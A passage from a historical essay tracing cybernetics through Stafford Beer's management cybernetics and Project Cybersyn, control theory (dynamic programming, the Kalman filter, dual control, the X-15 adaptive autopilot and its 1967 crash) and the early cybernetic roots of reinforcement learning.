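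Beer thought such corrections were unavoidable because no model of a company could be complete. In *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) he divided systems into simple, complex and exceedingly complex. A window catch is simple. Stockholding and industrial profitability are complex, but an operations researcher can model them. He assigned exceedingly complex systems to cybernetics, and his three examples were the economy, the brain and the company. He admitted that the classes had no sharp boundaries. He classed a company's profitability as complex and the company itself as exceedingly complex, so a system's class depends partly on what someone wants to know about it.

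Following Ashby's law of requisite variety, Beer held that if nobody can predict a company's troubles, its managers need enough different responses to meet them as they come. A board of directors is like Ashby's general, who could not dictate enough orders to match every enemy move, so other parts of the firm have to do most of the regulating.

### The cybernetic factory

In June 1960, at a symposium on self-organisation in Illinois, Beer discussed the fully automatic factory, then a fashionable idea. He compared it to a dog whose spinal cord a surgeon has cut off from the higher brain. Its reflexes still work, but it can't adapt, so a radical change in the market would kill it. He proposed to give the factory a brain made of three machines:

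| Machine | What it would do |
|---|---|
| T | Reduce figures on stocks, orders, money and production to a recognisable pattern, as the senses do |
| U | Search for a state that suits both the factory and its surroundings, as a homeostat would |
| V | Turn the chosen state into instructions for the plant |

Beer's department simulated part of this at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. The team grouped the mill's data into 19 "sensations", such as tons bought, and combined these into 12 measures, six mainly about the company and six about its environment. Staff plotted the measures every day on boards in an operations room. The calculations for the T-machine came from ordinary operational research. Managers stood in for the U-machine, which did not exist.

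Beer expected the U-machine to work by what he called mutual vetoing. The factory tries a way of operating and must try another if orders or profits leave their limits. If the new way suits the market but overloads the furnaces, the factory rejects that too. The search ends when both the factory and its market are within their limits.

Ashby had found the same difficulty in homeostats that had to suit several environments at once. If one in ten ways of operating a mill suits the factory and, independently, one in ten suits the market, a mill that tried a new way at random every week would take nearly two years on average to find one that suits both. It would have to endure the failures until then. Beer had also not decided which variable would show that the company was healthy, so the U-machine had no definite criterion for ending its search.

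### Ponds as managers

Beer hoped to find a U-machine instead of building one. An animal or a colony of animals already keeps itself alive in changing conditions, so he looked for a living system he could connect to a factory. He trained children to solve simultaneous equations by rewarding and correcting their responses, without teaching them the mathematics. He also designed languages for mice that used cheese, ladders and see-saws, but never built the apparatus.

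The experiments with smaller creatures went further:

| Organism | How Beer tried to connect it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean | Mixed iron filings with its food, so that electromagnets could affect it | Magnetised particles built up in the water, and any organisation that began to form collapsed |
| *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that responds to light | Shone a light into the tank and measured how much got through | The organisms tended to lie still, and pure cultures were hard to keep |
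| A tank of pond life, including a leech | Used lights and photocells again | Beer tinkered with it at night, but it never controlled anything |

Beer reported on these trials in 1962 and then stopped them. He had done the work in his spare time and had wanted an endowed project to pay for it. Money might have solved the problems with filings and cultures, but the more basic problem was linking the pond's survival to the steelworks' profits. A pond keeps itself within the limits it needs to survive, which helps a steelworks only if someone designs a connection so that the conditions that keep the pond healthy also keep the steelworks profitable. Pask had provided such a connection for his threads by raising the current when they responded to sound, but Beer never found an equivalent.

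Beer preferred ponds to computers because a computer prints its answer for someone to read, and he thought a controller only has to act on the answer. But a controller is hard to check if people can't see how it works out its answers, and Beer's organisms were also slow. He later recalled that one biological computer of the 1950s took four hours to solve an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes.

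### What the steel industry kept

Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, joined United Steel two days after Beer left. In a 2021 interview for The Santiago Boys, *Jonathan Rosenhead*, he remembered that people who had worked with Beer considered him "either a genius or a charlatan". Rosenhead thought that very few of Beer's innovative ideas about steel lasted, because they had depended on Beer's charisma.

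Simulation did last. Keith Tocher, whom Beer had hired, developed computer models in which each ingot left the furnace at a random time and spent a random time at each later stage. An analyst could run a model with one crane, then with two, and compare the output. Managers also played the models as games, making decisions while the program ran. Tocher wrote what Rosenhead called the world's first textbook on simulation. Rosenhead distinguished this work from cybernetics and thought simulation would have spread anyway, though United Steel began early.

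Much of SIGMA's work was ordinary too. Rosenhead's first job there dealt with stockholding rules for the organisation that ran shops and canteens for the armed forces. The firm had to do whatever work clients would pay for, which was operational research.

### The Viable System Model

After Beer gave up on using ponds as the U-machine, he gave that role back to people and redesigned the organisation around them. He called the result the Viable System Model, based it on the human nervous system, and published it in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). A viable system is one that can survive in a changing environment. He argued that every viable system has five functions, which he numbered.

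| System | Counterpart in the body | Job in a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organs and limbs with their own reflexes | The operating units, which mostly run themselves |
| 2 | Sympathetic nerves | Damping conflicts between units, for example when several hoard a scarce material |
| 3 | Base of the brain | Managing the present work of all the units together |
| 4 | Parts of the brain between the base and the cortex | Watching the outside world and planning ahead |
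| 5 | Cortex | Setting policy |

Suppose two of a firm's factories need the same alloy, and each orders extra in case the other takes it all. System 2 exists to calm this competition, with help from System 3, which has a wider view and can see that there is enough for both. If System 4 expects the alloy to become expensive, it may propose a different product. System 3 checks whether the factories could make it and, if not, sends the plan back. This continues until both systems can accept a plan. System 5 intervenes only in the largest decisions. Urgent warnings, which Beer called "algedonic" from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, can bypass the usual channels on their way up.

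The model is also recursive, so each factory should contain all five functions, and the firm should be one unit of a larger viable system, such as a national economy.

It is useful as a checklist. Beer noticed, for example, that foremen in neighbouring departments often warned each other of trouble while having tea, although no organisation chart showed this link. A firm that computerised each department separately could cut the link without knowing it.

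The model is harder to test as a theory of survival. Beer said that System 4 was a fiasco in most firms, yet those firms existed. He explained this by treating viability as a matter of degree, so that some organisations survive but struggle. The failure of an organisation that lacks a function therefore seems to confirm the model, but its survival doesn't refute it.

Beer's System 3 was essentially an operational research group that ran models of the whole firm. He complained that real firms often placed these groups inside one subsidiary, where they served that subsidiary's interests. The Viable System Model therefore makes operational research one part of a larger cybernetic system, whereas the usual claim is that operational research absorbed cybernetics.

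### Chile, 1971–1973

Beer got a chance to try the model on a national economy in Chile, where Salvador Allende, the socialist elected president in 1970, was rapidly nationalising industry. Fernando Flores, a young engineer and senior manager at the state development agency, CORFO, had worked for SIGMA's Chilean team as a student. He wrote to Beer in July 1971, and Beer arrived that November. Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) describes the resulting system, Project Cybersyn, which was to link factory models to the government through a fast data network.

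| Part | Purpose | How much of it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | A telex network linking firms to Santiago | In regular use, with firms sending figures once a day |
| Cyberstride | Programs that checked the figures and flagged unusual ones | First results in March 1972, then used on a growing number of firms |
| CHECO | A simulation of the economy, written with software from Forrester's group | Never got past the experimental stage |
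| Opsroom | A room with seven chairs and wall screens for making decisions | A prototype was ready around the end of 1972 but never went into regular operation |

Operations researchers visited plants with engineers, drew flow charts of production and chose a few figures to watch, including absenteeism as a measure of "social unease". The programs had to classify an odd figure as a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. According to Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, they did this with Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive.

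Suppose 100 firms each send ten figures a day, and one figure in fifty falls outside its expected range, producing 20 warnings. If each warning goes first to the factory, and managers there correct nine out of ten problems in time, only two warnings reach the level above. Beer wanted the government to choose in advance how long a factory had to solve a problem before anyone else heard of it. He called this "designing freedom", and his claim that Cybersyn would decentralise power depended on it.

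In practice the delay was missing. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without first notifying the factory managers. Firms sent their data and computers examined it, but the system was closer to fast central reporting than to Beer's design.

Estimates of Cybersyn's coverage differ. Beer wrote that by November 1972 the system included about 70 per cent of the nationalised economy and some 400 enterprises. Allende reported to Congress in May 1973 that it covered 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, though these earned half of the sector's revenue. The two percentages may measure different things, but the later, lower one is the safer guide.

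The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened to stop the distribution of goods. Flores set up an emergency centre that handled about 2,000 messages a day, so officials knew which roads were open and where fuel and trucks were needed. A CORFO official, Gustavo Silva, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. Silva gave this account about thirty years later, and it doesn't show how the government would have managed by telephone. But the government used the network again when the truck owners struck in August 1973, which suggests it was useful. In both strikes people read the messages and decided what to do, so the model of the nervous system contributed little to these successes.

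Flores concluded after the first strike that Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, hoarding or the threat of a coup. Beer drew the opposite lesson and extended his plans to distribution, consumption and government. In March 1972, months before the strike, he had proposed meters that people at home could use to signal pleasure or displeasure at a politician's speech. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn, and Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't met a single manager motivated by its central idea. He thought people accepted the work as a tool for "more effective traditional management".

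Critics abroad attacked Cybersyn for opposite reasons. In *New Scientist* the journalist Joseph Hanlon wrote that it greatly increased the power of those at the top, while Herbert Grosch, an American computer expert, didn't believe it could exist. Beer answered both angrily. Hanlon's fear was reasonable, because results went to CORFO before the factories heard of them, but the system covered too few firms and tracked too few variables to control anyone very closely.

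The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. Officers tried to understand the operations room, failed, and dismantled it. Medina (2011) concludes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the network helped the government survive the October strike and cut the delay in production statistics from about six months to a few days, but could not bring about the social change Beer wanted. She treats Cybersyn and Allende's socialism as two unfinished visions. We therefore can't tell from Cybersyn whether a complete Viable System Model would have worked.

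### Prizes, journals and followers

Operations research formally recognized the cybernetician Stafford Beer. The American society gave him its Lanchester Prize in 1966 for *Decision and Control*, whose subtitle is *The Meaning of Operational Research and Management Cybernetics*. He was president of the British society in 1970–71 (Rosenhead, 2006, *IFORS' Operational Research hall of fame Stafford Beer*) and then of the Society for General Systems Research.

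Cybernetics appears much less in the journals. Grogan (1994), in *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994*, lists eight papers by Beer in the British society's journal between 1954 and 1971. Their subjects include accounting, production charts and technical education, and only one, "What has cybernetics to do with OR", has cybernetics in its title. Beer presented much of his cybernetics at congresses in Namur, Belgium, and at the Illinois symposium. After 1971 the society's journal published nothing by him until 1983, and in 1984 it published his account of the Viable System Model. The only item Grogan lists in an American operations research journal is a 1965 commentary in *Management Science*.

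A list of Beer's own papers can't show how many other people used his ideas. His books sold, with *Decision and Control* reprinted seven times by 1988 and *Cybernetics and Management* appearing in ten translations, but that doesn't show that operations research courses taught the cybernetic chapters.

Interviewed for The Santiago Boys, Rosenhead gave a plausible reason why the field kept its distance from cybernetics. Operational research gained respect as it became more mathematical, because universities could teach its models and test them on data, whereas cybernetics "always seemed riskier". Rank also mattered, because Beer had written a theory for the boardroom, while operational researchers in British industry usually worked with production controllers rather than managing directors and were seldom asked about strategy.

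Ackoff did take some systems ideas into the mainstream. In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, published in *Management Science*, Ackoff (1971) proposed that every system either increases or decreases the variety of behaviour open to its parts. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, but two people handcuffed together can do less than either could separately. "Variety" was Ashby's term, but using it is a much smaller step than adopting homeostats or the law of requisite variety.

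British researchers later developed problem structuring methods, or "soft" operational research, which use less advanced mathematics. They included Rosenhead and John Friend, who pioneered an approach called strategic choice. The two advised the Venezuelan government under Hugo Chávez, where planning officials led meetings of state governors and mayors to agree on plans. Beer would have liked the attempt to let the people involved work out a solution. But Rosenhead thought that Beer's Chilean methods were hierarchical and might help those at the top control everyone else, and he called himself an operational researcher rather than a cybernetician. Rosenhead's methods share some of Beer's aims, but that doesn't make them descendants of the cybernetic factory.

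Beer drifted away from the operations research community and closer to Ackoff, according to INFORMS. His Viable System Model moved away from that community too. A 1986 workshop on the model at Manchester Business School led to a book of applications by academics, consultants and military users. Metaphorum, a group that continues Beer's work, still recommends the model to operational researchers.

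## Which cybernetic problems did control theory take over?

While Beer tried to bring the whole of cybernetics into industry, control engineers took only the parts they could calculate with. Hsue-shen Tsien, a professor of jet propulsion at Caltech, was one of the first to do so openly. His *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) kept only the parts that help someone design a controlled or guided system. Tsien noted that André-Marie Ampère had used the word "cybernetics" for the science of civil government, and thought it ironic that Wiener had borrowed it for a science that had grown rapidly because of wars between governments.

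The book grew out of a course on stability and control, and according to Caltech, Tsien wanted to put the subject on an equal footing with older branches of engineering. Gao (2014), in *Engineering Cybernetics*, draws attention to Tsien's point that most existing theory assumed engineers knew the properties of the system they were controlling, although these can change greatly and unpredictably. Ashby's autopilot with reversed connections is an extreme case of the same problem.

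### Decisions that affect later decisions

A thermostat responds only to the present temperature. Many decisions depend on the future too, and Bellman's dynamic programming handles this by giving each state a value that summarizes what is likely to follow from it.

Suppose a machine earns 10 a period when it is in good condition and 4 when it is worn. A good machine has a 0.5 chance of wearing out by the next period. A worn one stays worn unless the owner pays 5 for a repair, which makes it good from the next period on. Income one period later counts for only 0.9 as much. The values of the two states then satisfy these equations:

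value of good = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × value of good + 0.5 × value of worn)

value of worn = the larger of 4 + 0.9 × value of worn (leave it) and 4 − 5 + 0.9 × value of good (repair it)

Bellman's method works backwards from the last period. A repair in that period costs more than it saves, but a repair with two periods left is worth the cost.

| Periods left | Value if good | Value if worn and left alone | Value if worn and repaired |
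|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 11.2 | 13.7 |

With no end in sight, the values settle at about 65.9 for a good machine and 58.3 for a worn one.

In *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), Ronald Howard of MIT gave a quicter way to find them. The owner starts with any plan, such as never repairing, which makes a good machine worth 50.9 and a worn one 40. Repairing a worn machine once and then returning to the old plan would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 50.9, or 44.8. That is more than 40, so the owner switches to repairing worn machines and recalculates, getting 65.9 and 58.3. Now leaving a worn machine alone for one period would be worth 56.4, and repairing a good one as a precaution would be worth 64.3. Both are lower than the current values, and when no single change improves a plan, it is the best possible.

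A problem like this is a Markov decision process, meaning the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and the action. With 100 states and two possible actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰. Dynamic programming does not have to search them all, because the owner can improve the choice in each state separately, using the values to account for what happens afterwards. But the number of states can itself become enormous, a problem Bellman called "the curse of dimensionality". Forty machines, each good or worn, have about a trillion joint states.

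Operations researchers used dynamic programming for repairs and inventory, and control engineers used it for steering. Bellman himself carried the method between the two fields in *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961). Military funding helped shape it. Klein points out that military clients usually wanted numerical rules that people without mathematical training could follow, so proving that a best solution existed was not enough.

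Dynamic programming could also choose a gain. The steering gear in the first section brought the ship back with any gain between 0 and 2, and nothing in the theory said which was best. Suppose each step costs the square of the error plus the square of the correction. Doubling the error doubles every later error and correction, so the least total cost of starting with an error x must be P × x², for some constant P. Bellman's equation becomes

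P × x² = the smallest value, over all corrections u, of x² + u² + P × (x − u)²

The best correction is P/(1 + P) times the error. Putting this back into the equation gives P² = P + 1, so P is 1.62 and the best gain is 0.62. If corrections are weighted ten times as heavily, the best gain falls to 0.27. The mathematician Rudolf Kalman worked out the general theory for many variables in 1960, using the same kind of squared cost as the paint factory's linear decision rule.

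### Feedback on a forecast

To correct an error, a controller needs an estimate of it, and instruments are inaccurate. Wiener had dealt with this noise by finding the best fixed weights for a record of past measurements. Another of Kalman's 1960 papers replaced the record with a running estimate. The Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. This is feedback applied to an estimate, and the filter recalculates the fraction, called the gain, at every step.

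Suppose a boat is drifting and its navigator gets a radio fix every hour. Each hour of drift adds 1 to the variance (the average squared error) of the predicted position, and each fix has a variance of 2. The best gain is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

| Fix | Uncertainty of prediction | Gain | Uncertainty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
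| 2 | 2.5 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

If the navigator first predicts that the boat is 20 kilometres from shore and the fix gives 24, a gain of 0.75 makes the new estimate 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 23 kilometres. Early fixes count for more because the navigator knows little at the start. Once the gain has settled at 0.5, the filter is equivalent to exponential smoothing.

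Wiener's solution assumes a long record whose statistics never change. Kalman's solution works from the first measurement and allows those statistics to change, so if the radio gets worse, the gain falls. It also suited digital computers because it needs very little storage, keeping only the current estimate and its uncertainty instead of the whole record.

The filter can also estimate quantities that no instrument measures. If the boat's position fixes keep landing ahead of the predictions, a filter that includes speed as a variable raises its speed estimate. Satellite navigation receivers use the filter.

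The designer has to give the filter a model of how the system moves and how inaccurate the measurements are. If the designer sets the drift too low, the gain becomes too small and the estimate falls behind the boat. When the model is correct, the system is linear and the penalties are quadratic, a controller can use the filter's estimate as if it were exact. Simon had given production planners a similar result, known as certainty equivalence.

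### Acting in order to find out

That shortcut fails when the effects of the controller's actions are unknown. In Moscow, Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) began a series of papers on controllers that have to steer a system and investigate it at the same time.

Suppose a ship is 8 degrees off its heading and there is an even chance that its steering wires are crossed, so that every correction goes the wrong way. The steering gear can make two corrections, and the penalty after each is the square of the remaining error. A planner who considers only the average effect of a correction finds that it is zero and so does nothing. The error stays at 8, and the total penalty is 64 + 64 = 128. A dual controller first makes a correction of 1 degree. The error becomes 7 or 9, for an average penalty of 65. The controller can tell from the result whether the wires are crossed, so its second correction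 removes the error completely and the average total stays at 65.

If the compass is unreliable, a test of 1 degree may reveal nothing. A bigger test is more informative, but a test of u degrees adds u² to the average cost. Ashby's ultrastable machine also detected crossed wires, but only by letting the error grow until it passed a limit. Feldbaum's controller tests deliberately, and only when the information is worth the added cost.

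Dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance between controlling a system and testing it, provided that each state includes the controller's current beliefs about the system. *Dual control theory. IV* (Feldbaum, 1961) derived a general procedure for systems with memory and several inputs and outputs. But the curse of dimensionality makes the calculations impractical for most real systems. If a computer uses 100 levels to represent beliefs about each unknown quantity, five unknowns require 10 billion combinations for every physical state. Most engineers of the time instead built controllers that adjusted themselves during operation without planning any tests. Later researchers found workable approximations.

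### Autopilots that adjusted their own gain

Aircraft designers urgently wanted such controllers because moving the tail surfaces turns a plane sharply in dense air and hardly at all in thin air. A gain that is right at high altitude can therefore cause violent oscillation lower down. The usual solution was to choose a compromise gain, or to measure air conditions and look up a gain prepared in advance.

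The American air force began studying "self-adaptive" autopilots in 1956, and tested some on F-94 and F-101 aircraft. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the definition they used, which required a system to change its own parameters through "measurement, evaluation, and adjustment". That definition would also roughly fit Ashby's homeostat. The hardest test was on the X-15, a rocket plane that was launched from a bomber and flew to the edge of space and at more than six times the speed of sound. Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96 system first flew on the third X-15 in December 1961.

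The MH-96 compared the plane's rate of turn with the rate that an ideal aircraft would have reached after the same movement of the stick. It multiplied the difference by a gain and sent the result to the tail. With a high enough gain, the plane behaved almost like the ideal one in any air conditions. The system therefore raised the gain until the loop began to tremble at a known frequency, the first sign of instability, and lowered it when the tremble exceeded a preset level. This kept the gain near the limit at which a feedback loop begins to hunt, without any information about speed or altitude.

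The system worked well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controls on the other two X-15s in ordinary flight, but preferred it outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In the simulator, it kept the plane flyable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have flown the plane unaided.

The system could not identify the cause of a tremble, so it could lower the gain unnecessarily when turbulence, electrical noise or quick movements of the stick contained the same frequency. Very large signals saturated the electronics and hid the tremble, so the gain kept rising past the safe limit. The system also conflicted with the pilot. In 1962, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode worked against him, and he strayed far from the planned course (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025, *Investigation of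 Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*).

### The accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 towards 250,000 feet. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh trace the gain of its adaptive control system through the flight. About a minute after launch, an electrical disturbance, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, began to lower the gain.

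A low gain would have mattered little in dense air, but in thin air the X-15 steered with small rockets. To save fuel, the system switched these on when the average gain reached 90 per cent of its maximum and off when it fell to 60 per cent. The automatic rockets were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no instrument showing this. He changed to a separate hand control for the rockets, apparently misread a display, and turned the plane until it was flying sideways. It went into a spin at about 240,000 feet.

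During the spin, the large signals hid the tremble and the gain rose to its maximum. The plane came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air, where that gain was unsafe. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth as fast as they could move, 26 degrees a second. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams had no effective control of either. The plane broke up at about 60,000 feet, and Adams died.

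NASA's investigators put only part of the blame on the adaptive system. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr conclude that the experiment's arcing motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude, started the sequence. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off when the signs of trouble appeared. They also conclude that the adaptive system's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when he took manual control. The system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. Thompson and Welsh blamed the design, which worked as intended but did not allow for this combination of events. They also doubted that the benefits justified the complexity, since the fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily.

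*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The accident exposed how little theory stood behind the early adaptive systems. *Adaptive Control* (Bernhardsson and Åström) describes the 1950s and 1960s as a time when engineers had an idea, built it and flew it without analysis. From about 1970, theorists looked for adjustment rules that they could prove stable.

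Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, tested what that work had achieved by simulating the X-15 with both the old controller and a modern one, with 80 per cent of the effect of one tail surface removed. The aircraft was lost under the old controller and completed the flight under the modern one. An important difference is that the modern controller calculates how much of the error arises because the tail surfaces have reached their limits, and adapts only to the rest. Dydek and colleagues concluded that a modern design would have flown all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safely. The simulation is too simple to support that, because it did not include a pilot misreading a display, and it used a weakened tail surface to represent an electrical fault that had actually disturbed the gain and the rockets.

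NASA later returned to the idea cautiously, in the autopilot for its Space Launch System rocket, where the adaptive part adjusts a conventional controller. In 2013, engineers tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated launch paths. NASA (2015) also reports that a pencil-and-paper method from the X-15's era explains the fatal oscillation, and that engineers relying only on computer simulation might have missed it.

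### What control theory left out

Each of these methods requires a person to first list the possible states, decide what to measure and define the cost function. The MH-96 could change its gain, but it could not test whether the ideal aircraft was the right model to imitate. Control theory also had no general answer to Ashby's question of how the kitten learns where to sit by the fire.

Control theory also contributed little to the study of perception. A Kalman filter can combine a hundred radar readings of a ship, but it needs another system to find the ship in a photograph, the task Murray had set the Mark I perceptron. Control theory mostly left out brains as well, though it did not leave out people entirely. In *Modern Control System Theory and Human Control Functions*, Obermayer and Muckler examined for NASA how the new theory of optimal control applied to people operating controls.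 Their work continued Wiener's interest in the gun-pointer, but as a problem of designing equipment.

Klein describes how models of states and transitions transformed control engineering in the 1960s, and argues that attention shifted from the things the models represented to the properties of the models themselves. A theorist writing for the American Automatic Control Council defends the field's insistence on tractable and rigorous problems because it lets engineers give guarantees. This was a good reason to accept the shift, since a guarantee that an autopilot is stable is more useful to passengers than a theory of purpose.

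### K. S. Fu and intelligent control

Some engineers still wanted to restore the parts that control theory had left out. K. S. Fu, who worked on pattern recognition at Purdue University, had studied learning controllers since the mid-1960s. According to Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), *When control meets large language models*, Waltz and Fu helped establish the term "reinforcement learning" in 1965 for systems that change their behaviour in response to feedback. Reinforcement learning was later combined with dynamic programming. Fu's 1970 survey, reprinted in a journal as Fu (1986), *Learning control systems*, listed five ways for a controller to learn, including reinforcement learning and the use of pattern classifiers, which came from the same line of work as the perceptron.

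The terms *self-organising*, *adaptive* and *learning* entered control engineering without agreed meanings, and *Intelligent Learning Control* quotes Fu's remark that "the terminology war is still going on". Fu thought that "adaptive" and "learning" describe how a system behaves, while "feedback" and "self-organising" describe how it is built.

Fu (1971), in *Learning control systems and intelligent control systems*, proposed a meeting point between artificial intelligence and automatic control. The paper reviewed systems with a human controller, systems in which a person and a machine share control, and autonomous robots, which have to recognise objects and plan their own actions. In a chapter from the same year, Fu cited Nils Nilsson's work on a mobile robot, Minsky and Papert's on intelligent automata, and a mechanical arm that a computer guided by sight. Most of this came from the symbolic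 side of the split that Newell described. Fu was trying to join the two sides in the robot, which needs feedback to run its motors as well as a plan for its route.

Others had similar ideas, including Nakamura and Oda (1971), who subtitled *Heuristics and Learning Control* an introduction to intelligent control. But the fields did not merge, and a later survey by the control engineer Johnson and colleagues at Stanford still treated adaptive control, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence as three distinct approaches to learning. By the time Kokar, Antsaklis and colleagues (1988) held a panel on intelligent control, it had become a field of its own. Machine learning, which they traced partly to cybernetics and adaptive control, had by then developed different methods and aims from those of control engineers.

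## How did cybernetic methods reach modern machine learning?

Fu's 1970 list of ways for a controller to learn included reinforcement learning. Citations, a contract and written thanks document reinforcement learning's descent from cybernetics through an air force researcher who disagreed with Ashby about what brains try to achieve. Control engineers had the calculation for backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, first, but the researchers who made it famous found it another way.

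### Balancing a pole

Researchers often tested learning controllers on a cart that runs along a short track with a pole hinged on top. At each step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the trial ends when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. Widrow and Fred Smith trained an Adaline to balance the pole by imitating a controller that could already do it.

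Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers of Edinburgh wrote BOXES (1968), a program that learned to balance a pole without an example to imitate. They divided the possible situations into 225 "boxes", each covering a range of positions, angles and speeds. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after each kind of push, and it chose the push with the longer average. Suppose that in one box the pole fell 20 and 40 steps after left pushes in two trials, and 90 steps after a right push in another. The program pushes right, because 90 is more than the left average of 30. If the pole then falls after 10 steps, the average for right drops to 50, which is still higher than the average for left.

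BOXES learned only from failures, as the homeostat did, but it kept a separate record for each box, so a good choice in one could survive a mistake in another. Ashby had shown that a large search depends on keeping partial successes like this. The resemblance doesn't prove that Michie got the idea from Ashby, though, and Michie had discussed learning machines with Turing when both were wartime codebreakers. People had divided the problem into parts beforehand, as in Shannon's maze.

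Because the program learns only from failures, it has fewer chances to learn as it improves and the pole falls less often. The push that caused a fall may also have come long before it. Working out which earlier action caused a failure is called the credit assignment problem.

### Neurons that seek pleasure

Harry Klopf, who worked at an air force laboratory near Boston, argued in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972) that animals mainly try to maximize some quantity rather than maintain a steady state. He called such systems "heterostats" and thought animals were heterostats because each of their neurons was one.

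Klopf reached this idea by analogy. Brains and societies are both networks that adapt and recover from damage, so a neuron may resemble a person. People pursue happiness, as Aristotle had observed, so perhaps neurons do too. Klopf identified a neuron's pleasure with excitation and its pain with inhibition. He admitted that this reasoning was not rigorous, and said he pursued it only because experiments, including studies of epileptic brain tissue, seemed to support it.

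In the mechanism he proposed, a neuron waits a few hundred milliseconds or more after it fires. If further excitation arrives within about a second, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active when it fired. Over many repetitions, the neuron comes to fire when firing brings excitation.

Ashby had defined adaptation as keeping essential variables within limits. Klopf treated this as a subgoal, which animals pursue because their brains reward it. His kind of goal, maximising a quantity, is also mathematically more general. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described as maximising −(temperature − 20)², which is greatest at 20, but earning as much money as possible has no set level to maintain.

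Klopf placed his theory within cybernetics and named Wiener and Ashby as influences on research on both neural networks and heuristic programs. He grouped his neuron with Minsky's 1954 networks, Farley and Clark's networks, and the perceptron, all of which change their connections according to a signal that follows the response. The earlier machines got that signal from a separate teacher, whereas Klopf's neuron could learn from any excitation or inhibition.

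He also thought that the perceptron convergence theorem had misled researchers by encouraging them to look for a rule that would calculate what every unit in a deep network should have done. He doubted that any such rule could be simple, but backpropagation later showed that he was wrong.

### The Amherst project

From September 1977 to August 1980 the air force paid the University of Massachusetts at Amherst to find out whether networks of goal-seeking units could behave intelligently. Klopf was the air force's project engineer. One of the principal investigators, Michael Arbib, had studied with Wiener, and another, William Kilmer, had modelled part of the brain stem with McCulloch. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton wrote the final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), in which they thanked Klopf for "a set of ideas so rich in possibilities" and contrasted his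 theory with Ashby's homeostat. This is direct evidence that ideas passed from cybernetics to machine learning researchers.

Barto and Sutton adopted only part of Klopf's theory. They found problems with always treating a change in a unit's input as its reward, and moved to models with a separate reward input, which Klopf had wanted to eliminate. They kept his emphasis on seeking more of something and on the order of events, so that a result changes only the connections that were active shortly before it.

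Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two neuronlike units to balance a pole on a cart, in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. One unit chose the pushes. For each box, or range of cart and pole states, it kept a fading trace of its recent pushes. If a trace shrinks by a tenth at each step, a push made ten steps before a fall gets 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, as much blame as one made at the fall.

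The other unit, the critic, learned to predict failure. When the cart moved into a new box, the system rewarded its recent pushes if the predicted risk of failure had fallen and penalised them if it had risen. The system could therefore learn at every step, not only when the pole fell.

Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, report that BOXES balanced the pole for 72,000 steps after 600 trials, and that the 1983 system balanced it for more than 60,000 steps within 100 trials. They also simulated the 1983 system themselves, with and without the critic, in ten runs of 100 trials each.

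| System | Average steps before failure, after 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Without the critic | 1,578 |
| With the critic | 131,297 |

The critic clearly made a great difference, but the average may not describe a typical run. The simulation stopped any trial at 500,000 steps, so the average would be much the same if a quarter of the runs reached that limit and the rest failed early. Rosen and colleagues achieved a higher average, above 400,000 steps, by rewarding the controller whenever it returned to a box. That rule suits pole-balancing, where repeating the same movements counts as success, but it would work poorly for getting out of a maze.

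These were all simulations. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, tested the 1983 controller on a real pendulum and found that it improved as it learned. They believed they were the first to do this.

### Q-learning and Bellman

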